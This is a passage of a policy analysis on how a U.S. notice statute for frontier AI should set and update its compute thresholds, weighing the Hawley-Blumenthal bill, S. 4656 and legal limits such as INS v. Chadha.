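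The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but it would take effect only after Congress approved it by joint resolution. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* interprets this as lawmakers reserving the right to decide when to move the threshold. Requiring approval is a strong protection against loosening the definition, which matters here because the Energy Department runs the Genesis platform and Congress might one day need to watch the department.

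The same protection would slow efforts to tighten the definition. A joint resolution needs the approval of both chambers and the President's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto, so a president who preferred fewer notices could block a stricter definition. The threshold might therefore stay at 10^26 for years.

Leaving it there has a large effect. The table assumes that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third of the previous year's level, and that the largest training runs grow fivefold a year. The last column shows how much compute a model at the new threshold would have needed with today's algorithms.

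| What happens to a 10^26 threshold | After two years | Equivalent today |
|---|---|---|
| An official raises it in line with the largest runs | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.3 × 10^28 |
| Nobody changes it | 10^26 | 9 × 10^26 |
| It falls to a third each year | 1.1 × 10^25 | 10^26 |

If an official used the FRONTIER Act's power to raise the threshold in step with the largest training runs, a model could need 225 times as much effective compute to trigger notice as it does now. The committees could receive the same number of notices each year and not realize how much more capable the models below the threshold had become.

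Gillibrand's S. 4656 leaves the choice to the Secretary of Defense, which is fast but lets the department decide how much to tell Congress about its own models. The bill also doesn't require the Secretary to tell the committees about changes to the guidance on reportable incidents. The European Commission has a similar power to amend the AI Act's thresholds, but uses it to regulate other people's models.

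Maldonado suggests that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing center, develop a definition based on capabilities and update it regularly. The center is further from the programs than the Secretary of Defense is, but it is still part of the executive branch.

Courts probably wouldn't correct a definition that was too narrow. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* notes that recent legal changes make it harder for agencies to update definitions quickly. One of these is the end of Chevron deference, under which courts accepted agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear statutes. A company could sue to stop an agency from widening a definition if the change cost it money. But when a department narrows a definition that applies to its own secret program, hardly anyone outside knows about the change or has grounds to sue.

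A notice statute should probably make its triggers easier to tighten than to loosen. The inspector general could lower a threshold or add a capability immediately, on the advice of technical experts. Any loosening would need a joint resolution, as in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The President's signature would be less of an obstacle here, since a president would rarely veto a measure that reduced the executive's duties. A drafter can't give the committees a veto over looser thresholds, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can change legal rights and duties only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the President.

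In its comments on California's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, LawAI (2025) recommends regular reviews, set procedures and a competent updater with enough data, money and expert advice. It also suggests a purpose clause that limits how far future updates can go, mainly to reassure legislators who worry that an agency will extend a law too far. The risk for a notice statute is that updates will narrow it too far, so its purpose clause should set a minimum scope. It could state, for example, that no update may exclude a model at least as capable as one that has already triggered a notice.

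If the thresholds are easy to tighten, an administration that resented the law could also lower them so far that important notices got lost among hundreds of trivial ones. The statute could deal with this by requiring separate notices only for crossings that would have counted under the original thresholds and putting the others in a monthly list.

Some changes, such as replacing a test that has become too easy, don't clearly tighten or loosen the triggers. Such a change would count as loosening and need approval from Congress if at least one past model that triggered notice under the old test wouldn't do so under the new one.

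The statute should also provide for the possibility that nobody updates its numbers. The Hawley-Blumenthal program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, and a notice duty with a similar end date could lapse just because Congress was busy. A safer design would make the duty permanent and put the time limit on the numbers. If a year passed without a completed review, the compute threshold would automatically fall to a third of its previous level, which would give officials who thought this too strict a reason to finish the review.
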